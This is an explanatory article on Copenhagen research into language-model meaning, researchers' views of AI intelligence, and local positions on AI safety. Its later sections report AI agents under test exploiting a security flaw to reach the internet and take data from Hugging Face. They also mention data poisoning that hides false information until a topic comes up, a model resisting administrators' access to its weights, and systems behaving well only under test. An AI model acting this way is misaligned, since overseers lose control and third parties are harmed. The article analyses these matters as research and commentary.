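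Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, disagree on that last point. They tested 21 generative language models and found that the stronger ones still match vision better if the captions are clean and informative. The correlation between this match and scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, was 0.66 for detailed human captions but only 0.26 for short synthetic ones. The best vision and language pairs shared just over three neighbours in ten, compared with about five in ten for two models of the same kind. But they used 1,024 pairs at a time, so their result doesn't remove the worry about fine detail.

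Researchers also disagree about whether the remaining gap will close. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that what the two kinds of representation share includes subtle distinctions that agree with human judgements. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues argue in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) that no linear map can align the two, and that scale won't help because the mismatch is in the data. Li and colleagues had left this question open for some concepts. Their scores are compatible with a permanent mismatch, since a rotation can bring most images near the right 100 words without fitting exactly.

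Coarse agreement is still somewhat useful for Søgaard's purposes. It could be enough to connect "dog" with dogs and "wrench" with wrenches, but probably not to tell a wolf from a husky.

### Six positions on meaning

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the whole debate by four yes-or-no choices:

- Do language models have inferential semantics?
- Do they have referential semantics because of something internal, namely a world model?
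- Do they have it because of external causes, such as the people who wrote the training text?
- Do only chatbots have it, because they learn from human feedback?

Four yes-or-no questions give 16 combinations of answers. A footnote reduces these to 12, because the answers to the last two can't both be yes. Søgaard finds that people have argued for five of the combinations, and adds a sixth.

| Position | Relations between words | Reference through a world model | Reference through external causes |
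|---|---|---|---|
| All syntax | No | No | No |
| Inference only | Yes | No | No |
| World model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Communicative chain | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chatbots only | Yes | No | Only for chatbots |
| Søgaard's position | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Søgaard puts Bender and Koller in the "all syntax" group, along with the philosopher John Searle. Søgaard replies that models are too small to memorise their training text. A model that hasn't memorised a Shakespeare sonnet has to predict how it continues, and he argues that predicting well requires some grasp of how things relate. He suspects that most people in this group would accept "inference only" if pressed, and that the remaining disagreement is about how to define syntax.

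Søgaard's earlier papers took the "world model" position. The "communicative chain" position starts from how names work. People who have never seen the Andromeda galaxy can refer to it because they belong to a community that uses the name. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the proposal that models inherit reference in much the same way. Søgaard thinks this is too permissive by itself. A model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would have the right causal connection to human text, but nobody would credit it with understanding.

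Søgaard argues against the "chatbots only" view by imagining a language model so good at dialogue that the final training with human feedback changes none of its weights. The original and the chatbot are identical, but on that view only the chatbot's words refer to anything. After people have copied both many times, some copies would understand language and others wouldn't. Søgaard calls this absurd, but it may not be, since a perfect forgery is physically identical to a real banknote and still isn't money, because of where it came from. The thought experiment is also a problem for Søgaard's sixth position, which lets external causes fix what proper names refer to. Under that position, two identical models with different histories could refer to different people.

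According to the sixth position, a world model fixes the meaning of words such as colour terms, while names get their meaning through communicative chains. Søgaard claims empirical support only for what he calls weak referential semantics, a connection to some representation of the world, such as a vision model's vectors. Strong referential semantics would be a connection to the world itself.

### Why a steam governor understands nothing

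If matching structure is enough for meaning, very simple machines might have meaning too. James Watt's centrifugal governor has two weighted arms that swing outwards as a steam engine speeds up, which closes a valve and slows the engine. The angle of the arms closely follows the engine's speed, and philosophers have long argued about whether the governor therefore represents that speed.

Søgaard argues that the governor doesn't understand speed because it has no world model. He defines a world model as something that can be drawn as a graph of concepts. Some of its relations must be recognisable, such as "is a kind of" or distance in time, and it must cover a sizeable share of everyday concepts. The governor tracks only one quantity, so it doesn't cover enough. Søgaard compares this to a list of two word pairs, which is too short to count as an English–German dictionary.

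This definition excludes the governor, but mostly by setting a minimum size, and he admits that there is no principled cut-off. It covers WordNet, a database of English words and their relations, which he names as a possible world model. Because he equates having a world model with having inferential semantics, a database that only responds to lookups would seem to have inferential semantics too. How a system uses its structure must also matter, and he takes this up when he turns to reference.

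### Two objections

*Why machines do not understand* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2024) replies directly to Søgaard's first paper on the subject, from 2022. Landgrebe and Smith argue that Søgaard confuses language in use with stored symbols. In their view, people intend something when they speak, and the relations between their words come from talking about reality. A written sentence keeps only syntactic traces of those intentions. A model learns the distribution of these traces, and its output gains meaning only when a human reads it. They compare calling the traces "inferential semantics" to defining flying as moving in the air and then jumping up and down.

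The two sides disagree less about the facts than this suggests. Landgrebe and Smith accept that models can encode synonymy and family relationships, which is much of what Søgaard means by inferential semantics. They also hold that machines can never have a will or consciousness because nobody can model these mathematically, but they mostly refer readers to their book for the argument.

Søgaard's best answer is that having meaning differs from being conscious of it. This addresses awareness but not intention, and if meaning requires somebody to intend something, matching geometry can't supply that intention. His appeal to external causes helps a little, since the people who wrote the training text had intentions. But so did the people who wrote the books in a library, and nobody thinks those books understand what they say. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) makes a similar point against world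 models, describing one as "a representation without a practice". Søgaard's experiments can't settle this, because the disagreement is about what counts as meaning.

The second objection is that shared structure doesn't fix what words refer to. The mathematician Max Newman argued in 1928 that a claim about structure alone gives almost no information, because almost any collection of the right size has relations with that structure. In the toy case, three cities with the right distances between them would fit "cat", "dog" and "wolf" as well as the three animals do.

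Søgaard replies that the structure in a language model isn't arbitrary, because cosine similarity is a fixed measure and many of the relations are recognisable. This answers the charge that a match is trivial, but the same structure can still match several things. He cites evidence that word vectors align with images, brain recordings and databases of facts, and the alignment alone doesn't determine whether "dog" refers to dogs, pictures of dogs or the brain's response to dogs.

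He also borrows the philosopher Nicholas Shea's condition that the matching structure must explain why the system succeeds. Søgaard argues that models use distances between vectors to draw analogies, and that models whose structure is closer to other representations tend to perform better. Herbst and colleagues' results support this for knowledge exams but not for mathematical word problems, where they found no significant correlation. If Søgaard is right, the match is not accidental, but he also needs the external causes to rule out the cities. On that account, "dog" means dogs because the people who wrote the text were talking about dogs. His sixth position allows for this, but he doesn't work out how the internal and external causes combine.

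In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière frame the question as whether a text-trained model's vectors are ever about things like dogs, uranium or elections. Søgaard's work makes it plausible that the vectors have the right structure to be about such things, but his argument that they are about them is less complete.

### What researchers mean by "intelligence" and "knowledge"

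Anna Rogers at ITU has been more cautious. In June 2023, when she was a programme chair of the main conference in computational linguistics, she told ITU (2023) that generative AI was a remarkable achievement but less advanced than many headlines implied. For that reason, the conference's special theme was "reality check". Her judgement applied to the models of early 2023. She also explained that a model learns enough language and enough facts about the world to be useful by predicting missing words many times.

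Rogers later helped survey researchers on what they mean by "intelligence". The survey, published as *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Thorn Jakobsen et al., 2025), collected complete answers from 303 researchers between November 2024 and January 2025. More than 80% considered generalisation, adaptability and reasoning relevant to intelligence, and for each of the three, more than half thought the language models of the time lacked it. Only 29% called those systems intelligent, while about 40% expected future systems built on similar technology to be.

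About 56% of students called current language models intelligent, but 77% of senior researchers disagreed. When asked to pick intelligent entities from a list, respondents chose the models less often than ants but more often than amoebas.

Respondents judged the systems more favourably on understanding than on intelligence. Only about a third thought the systems lacked understanding, whereas a 2022 survey had found an even split on whether text-only models could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Many researchers apparently think a system can understand language without being intelligent, which is roughly what Søgaard's position allows. But respondents used their own notions of understanding, which may have differed from one another's and from his. They were also volunteers, mostly academics, and their answers are about the models of two years ago.

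Søgaard has also tried to make "know" more precise. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar et al., 2024), a UCPH paper he co-wrote, adapts philosophers' definitions of knowledge to language models and proposes ways to test for the most relevant ones. It also surveys 100 philosophers and computer scientists on which definitions they prefer and whether a language model can really know something. The choice of definition matters because a model can give a correct answer by luck, and most philosophers wouldn't count a lucky guess as knowledge.

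### A poet's view of AI and art

Søgaard discussed AI and art in the Weekendavisen interview, published on 12 November 2026. Denmark's culture minister, Zenia Stampe, and the entrepreneur Martin Thorborg had recently clashed over AI on the debate programme *Debatten*. Boye thought the exchange showed how easily people fall into one of two unproductive positions, either that AI will lead culture to new heights or that it will destroy human-made art.

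Søgaard rejects both views, as a researcher and as a poet. According to the newspaper's summary of his opinion, running away screaming is no use, and people should instead make a pact with AI. The pact should focus on thoughtfulness and *lighed*, not on "the old song" about what is special to humans. The Danish word *lighed* can mean equality or likeness. Likeness would fit his papers, in which people and machines could both understand language.

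## How do the Copenhagen groups stand towards alignment and AI safety?

The Copenhagen groups have no common position on AI safety. Some of their technical work is useful for alignment, although most of the researchers seem to have done it for other purposes. CPAI, Søgaard's centre at UCPH, has become a meeting place for critics of the field, while a few people at the same university work on catastrophic risk.

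### What "safe" meant at DTU in 2019

Before chatbots, "safe AI" could mean roughly what "trustworthy AI" means now. Hansen (2019), in *Hvad er Safe AI?* ("What is safe AI?"), set out eight principles from DTU Compute. In this sense, a safe system:

- is secure, which means that it has passed tests, behaves as planned and withstands well-informed attackers
- is aware of its own role and uncertainty, and can refuse to act
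- can keep a secret, because privacy protection is part of its design
- has well-defined values, without stereotypes or bias, and understands emotions
- has social skills, such as recognising what its users know
- understands power, meaning the context and consequences of data and actions
- is documented, so that people can get an explanation of its decisions
- is open source, with public methods, code and test results.

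Several of these overlap with alignment. A system that behaves as planned is close to the definition of an aligned one, and a system that vetoes its own uncertain actions would be easier to supervise. Hansen also wrote that developers can make a system's decisions follow a specific set of values, but Hansen's examples are about avoiding prejudice.

None of the principles covers the harder alignment problems, such as a system that behaves well only because it recognises a test, or one that resists being corrected or switched off. Hansen wanted the principles to rest on "concrete and realistic" technology, and in 2019 these problems were mostly theoretical. Two of the principles could make matters worse today, because a capable system that understands power could use that understanding against its developers, and anyone who can download an open model can try to remove its safeguards.

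At the time, Hansen also wrote that in many cases it was technically possible to explain an AI system's decisions. The 2025 paper on noise in heat maps, which Hansen co-wrote, is more cautious about such explanations.

### Tools that alignment researchers can use

Alignment researchers who read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble can use CopeNLU's faithfulness tests to judge how far to trust that reasoning. The group is also moving into security, and has recruited for a project, led by Augenstein and Atanasova, on making language models less likely to learn false information. In what seems to be the same project, it aims to develop a theory of language-model security, new evaluation protocols and new methods for mechanistic interpretability (working out what computations a model's internal parts carry out). This work would be useful for alignment because an attacker could plant false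 information in training data, and the model might behave normally until the subject came up.

Alignment also raises the question of whose knowledge and values a model should reflect. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, a study that Augenstein co-wrote, measured how varied models' claims about the world are. They put 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics to 27 language models, released between late 2022 and 2025. Another model split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million separate claims. The researchers then grouped claims that implied each other, a technique they took from work on detecting made-up answers, and calculated the diversity of each model's claims:

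D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of claims that belong to group i. A model that makes four different claims equally often has a diversity of 4. If it makes one of them 85% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, its diversity is about 1.8. Samples from a more varied model tend to miss more of its rare claims, which would make the comparison unfair. Wright and colleagues therefore estimated how completely each sample covered a model's claims and cut the samples down to equal coverage.

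Diversity rose over time in every model family except Qwen, contrary to the common view that models' output is static or getting narrower. But all the models were less varied than the top 40 Google results for the same topics. GPT-5, the most varied model, averaged a diversity score of 2,621, compared with 3,110 for the search results. Giving models search results to work from raised their average score from about 940 to about 1,600. Small models scored about 400 points higher than large ones.

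A high diversity score isn't always good, because a model that gives three different dates for the same battle is more varied than one that always gives the right date. Small models may have scored higher partly because they make more mistakes. Wright and colleagues suspect instead that large models memorise more and therefore repeat themselves. They acknowledge that diversity has to be considered together with accuracy, which they didn't measure.

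They also compared the models' claims with Wikipedia articles about eight countries. For five of the countries, the claims matched the English articles significantly better than those in the local language, and the reverse was true for none. This is partly to be expected, since the researchers asked their questions in English. But people who use a model in English to learn about another country are likely to get the English-language view of it.

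UCPH researchers have studied values in a similar way. The publications listed on the Pioneer Centre for AI's page *Isabelle Augenstein* include a survey of cultural awareness in language models and a paper on specialising models to simulate how people around the world answer surveys. The second paper is about the whole distribution of answers, which matters because a model that always gives the majority's answer leaves out everyone else. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) cites earlier work by the UCPH researchers in an audit that uses invented personal dilemmas to look for a bias towards individualism or collectivism.

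Developers can use such studies to learn which values a model expresses, but somebody still has to decide which ones it should express. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) summarises an earlier survey in which Ilias Chalkidis of UCPH found that the leading AI companies reduce this question to three aims: helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. Chalkidis considers this too narrow and technocratic.

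### Can anyone measure what an agent wants?

Alignment researchers want to detect whether an AI agent has acquired a goal that nobody gave it. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure this objectively.

One existing measure of goal-directedness scores a mouse in a maze by how well the hypothesis "it is trying to get the cheese" predicts its moves. A mouse that wanders at random gets the lowest score, and one that always takes the single best route gets the highest. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that in a maze without cheese, every move is equally good, so wandering looks the same as searching. This isn't a serious problem, because the measure gives a mouse in that maze a score of zero, which seems right.

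Their better objection is that the same behaviour fits many goals. A mouse that runs towards the cheese may want that piece, any food at all, or to keep the cheese from another mouse. Adding a second mouse also makes the calculation much harder, because each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the work grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

Another approach is to look for goals inside the model. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that goals aren't encoded in a form such a classifier can find, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal.

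This is weak evidence, because sorting data points into two classes is not much like pursuing a goal over time. They also used the model's weights, whereas the approach they criticise uses activations, the values a model computes while it runs. They admit that their choice of classifier may be at fault, although they tried both linear and non-linear ones.

They propose putting agents in realistic simulations and observing their behaviour instead of measuring their goals. They also accept that the existing measures may be useful rules of thumb, so their practical disagreement with alignment researchers is smaller than the paper's title suggests. In one of their examples, a language model tries to stop administrators from getting access to its weights. If a safety team can predict the model's behaviour by assuming that it has this goal, the team has a good reason to restrict it, whether or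 not the model objectively has the goal.

### The case against AI safety as a field

Rajcic and Chalkidis presented their papers at CPAI's workshop on critical AI safety on 1 and 2 October 2026. Carlsberg Foundation's *Critical AI Safety Workshop* (2026) records a grant of DKK 66,000 to Søgaard for the event. Center for Philosophy of AI's *1st Workshop on Critical AI Safety* lists the journalist Adam Becker, Shazeda Ahmed of the University of California, Los Angeles, and Mollie Gleiberman as the keynote speakers. Hin-Yan Liu, a UCPH legal scholar, spoke about how people construct AI's existential risk. Liu also works on existential and global catastrophic risks, according to University of Copenhagen's *Hin-Yan Liu*.

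In the Center for Philosophy of AI's call for papers (*CFP*), the organisers question the evidence behind AI safety research. They write that definitions of artificial general intelligence vary, and that experts' estimates of the risk of catastrophe differ so much "as to be meaningless". They also object that the field's formal methods rest on a narrow set of philosophical assumptions, and that its researchers often publish without peer review.

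The estimates differ widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 10% to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, considers the risk much lower than that of a nuclear holocaust. Hinton calls all such numbers wild guesses.

But disagreement doesn't show that the risk is low. Someone who thinks forecasts of 0.1% and 20% are equally likely to be right should put the risk at about 10%, which is very high for a catastrophe. That calculation is only as good as the forecasts, and the organisers are right that these are poor evidence, but they are equally poor evidence for ignoring the problem.

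Asking about particular kinds of harm may work better than asking for one number. Researchers from the University of Queensland and MIT surveyed 272 experts on AI risk, who judged AI a severe threat to national security, finance and the information technology sector, according to the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026). However, people who think the risk is small are less likely to specialise in it.

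Predictions of when AGI will arrive are hard to check because AGI has no definition. The missing definition matters less for safety, because a developer can test whether a system can break into computers without deciding whether it is AGI.

The best reply on peer review comes from one of the workshop's own papers, in which Chalkidis and Søgaard counted more than 2,000 papers on AI safety at leading peer-reviewed AI conferences in 2025, up from about 600 in 2022. Their definition of AI safety is broad and includes bias and factual errors, so the count is little guide to the amount of research on human extinction. But critics have a similar problem, because hardly any scholarly publications systematically develop the case against worrying about existential risk, according to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), which takes the arguments it examines from popular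 media.

Chalkidis and Søgaard complain that safety research overlooks deskilling (the loss of abilities that people stop practising) and addiction to AI assistants. They searched for keywords in the technical documentation of seven companies' models and in the titles and abstracts of conference papers. The companies paid much more attention to hate speech, illegal content, malicious use and factual errors than to these risks. Of about 18,000 conference papers in 2025, ten were about threats to cognition or mental health. Two were about addiction, and none was about deskilling.

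These numbers cover only technical conferences, and psychologists and education researchers publish elsewhere. The results also don't fit the call for papers very well. The organisers describe a field preoccupied with existential risk, whereas Chalkidis and Søgaard describe one that works mostly on harmful content and wrong answers. They left loss of control out of their count, so their results don't show how much attention it gets. Critics of "AI safety" therefore need to say which of these fields they mean.

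### Money and social background

The organisers also criticise who funds AI safety and who works in it. They name Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as early proponents, and describe the culture around the field as white, male, Western and educated at elite American universities. They mention accusations that it promotes eugenics, classist thinking and "hypercapitalism", without saying who made them. They ask whose future such people have in mind when they talk about saving humanity.

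The field's funding doesn't settle whether its claims are true. They have to be checked against the evidence, whoever paid for the research. Likewise, the workshop's funding from a foundation that controls a brewery is no reason to doubt its papers.

The charge is stronger when it comes to funding, which does influence which problems researchers work on and whose warnings politicians hear. Chalkidis and Søgaard think academics tend to follow the AI industry's priorities because the industry has the computing power and hires much of the talent. One of their remedies for addiction is for assistants to encourage people to use them less, but companies that earn money from use have little reason to develop this. They therefore want public information campaigns and regulation. They admit that their explanation of the industry's priorities rests heavily on their own perception.

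Ninell Oldenburg's doctoral research at CPAI goes further into the field's social side. The Center for Philosophy of AI's *Dismantling AI Safety* announced a seminar in spring 2026 on three of her papers, about visions of the future, assumptions about intelligence, and gender in the AI safety literature. In MINT's *Ninell Oldenburg*, she describes her work in more conciliatory terms than the seminar's title, and hopes that understanding what drives different views of AI risk will lead to "better, more practical solutions".

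*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) is about the first of these subjects. It analyses "sociotechnical imaginaries", shared visions of the future that influence what institutions fund and regulate. For example, it examines how people who warn of an AGI apocalypse see the present social order, and how much power they think humans still have to prevent a disaster. This kind of research can show why a government took one risk more seriously than another, but showing that the government was wrong would also require comparing the risks.

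### The break-in at Hugging Face

The workshop's abstracts were due on 1 July 2026. Later that month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. People who worry about losing control of AI can now cite a recorded incident as well as theory.

Søren Hauberg of DTU discussed the incident in a promotional article, Computerworld's *AI udvikler sig hurtigere, end vi kan nå at forstå den* (2026). According to the article, the agents lacked data they needed for a task, so they used a security flaw to access the internet and took the data from Hugging Face.

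If the agents broke in only because they lacked data, OpenAI could have prevented the break-in by supplying it. But an agent might break out of a test for other reasons, such as to find out how it is being scored, and supplying data wouldn't prevent that. Rajcic and Søgaard might object that any motive is an interpretation. Different interpretations still lead to different predictions, which researchers could test by repeating the task in a sealed environment with the data supplied and checking whether the agents still try to get out.

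For Hauberg, the main lesson was that OpenAI apparently can't manage ordinary system configuration. He added that today's agents have nothing resembling a moral compass, and he wants technical mechanisms that limit what they may do and let people intervene when they go too far. He also wants thorough testing before AI takes over central tasks. He cites self-driving cars as a model, since companies introduced them in small areas under set conditions and then slowly expanded to more places. He says that with language models and agents, by contrast, "it's just the Wild West".

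Hauberg expects large gains from AI, but he would like models to indicate when their answers are uncertain, as Hansen's second principle required in 2019. A language model's output recently included the claim that matrix exponential functions are linear, and he noticed the error only because he knew the subject. The claim is badly wrong, since doubling the matrix squares the result instead of doubling it.

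The break-in is evidence that agents can get past their developers' limits and harm outsiders, but it is much weaker evidence about human extinction. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control.

### Other views of catastrophe

Morten Axel Pedersen, UCPH's deputy prorector for AI, also sees enormous risks but doesn't accept the best-known scenarios. In *Mens it-giganterne selv begynder at slå bremserne i* (Computerworld, 2026), an interview published in September after Amodei called for slower development of the most advanced models, he expects a more realistic catastrophe to start somewhere other than with the machines. The article links AI to the technology companies' profits and a basic income, so he probably means economic upheaval. That could happen alongside a loss of control, and preparing for one doesn't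 rule out preparing for the other.

Thore Husfeldt, an algorithms researcher at ITU, took a similar view in 2019. Arildsen (2019), in *Skal vi frygte kunstig intelligens?* ("Should we fear artificial intelligence?"), reports that Husfeldt was less afraid of a robot takeover than of people with bad values using AI for total surveillance. Husfeldt thought surveillance was difficult to resist, and gave the example of a man who drinks three large beers in an hour and then gets into his car. Data from the man's credit card, phone and car lock could be used to stop him before he drove off, and it is hard to argue that his privacy matters more than the children he might run over.

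But he didn't dismiss the takeover. He described the well-known thought experiment in which a computer ordered to make a million paperclips kills everyone so that nobody can interfere, and said something similar was possible. He also asked whether funders should support a project that might be a first step towards general AI. He thought AI researchers might one day have to describe their safety precautions in grant applications, as researchers who work with infectious diseases do.

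Denmark also has a small community that is mainly concerned with catastrophic risk. In February 2026, the Copenhagen ACX meetup group invited people who wanted to reduce existential risk from AI to its *Copenhagen ACX-Risk from AI—Conference*, an afternoon and evening event in Brøndby, a suburb of Copenhagen. The Danish AI Safety Conference was planned as the first national conference on the subject, with room for 60 people, on a Saturday in late August at the same address. The programme included talks on interpretability and governance, and a keynote by Rasmus Herlo, an assistant professor at UCPH. There doesn't seem to be public confirmation that the conference went ahead, or a public account of what the speakers said.

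Some younger researchers move between the university and the AI safety field. Frederik Hytting Jørgensen, a doctoral student at UCPH's Copenhagen Causality Lab, works on the mathematical and conceptual foundations of machine intelligence and is "especially excited about projects that may make AI safer". Jørgensen was a fellow at the London Initiative for Safe AI in 2025 and later a winter fellow on the risk management team at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.
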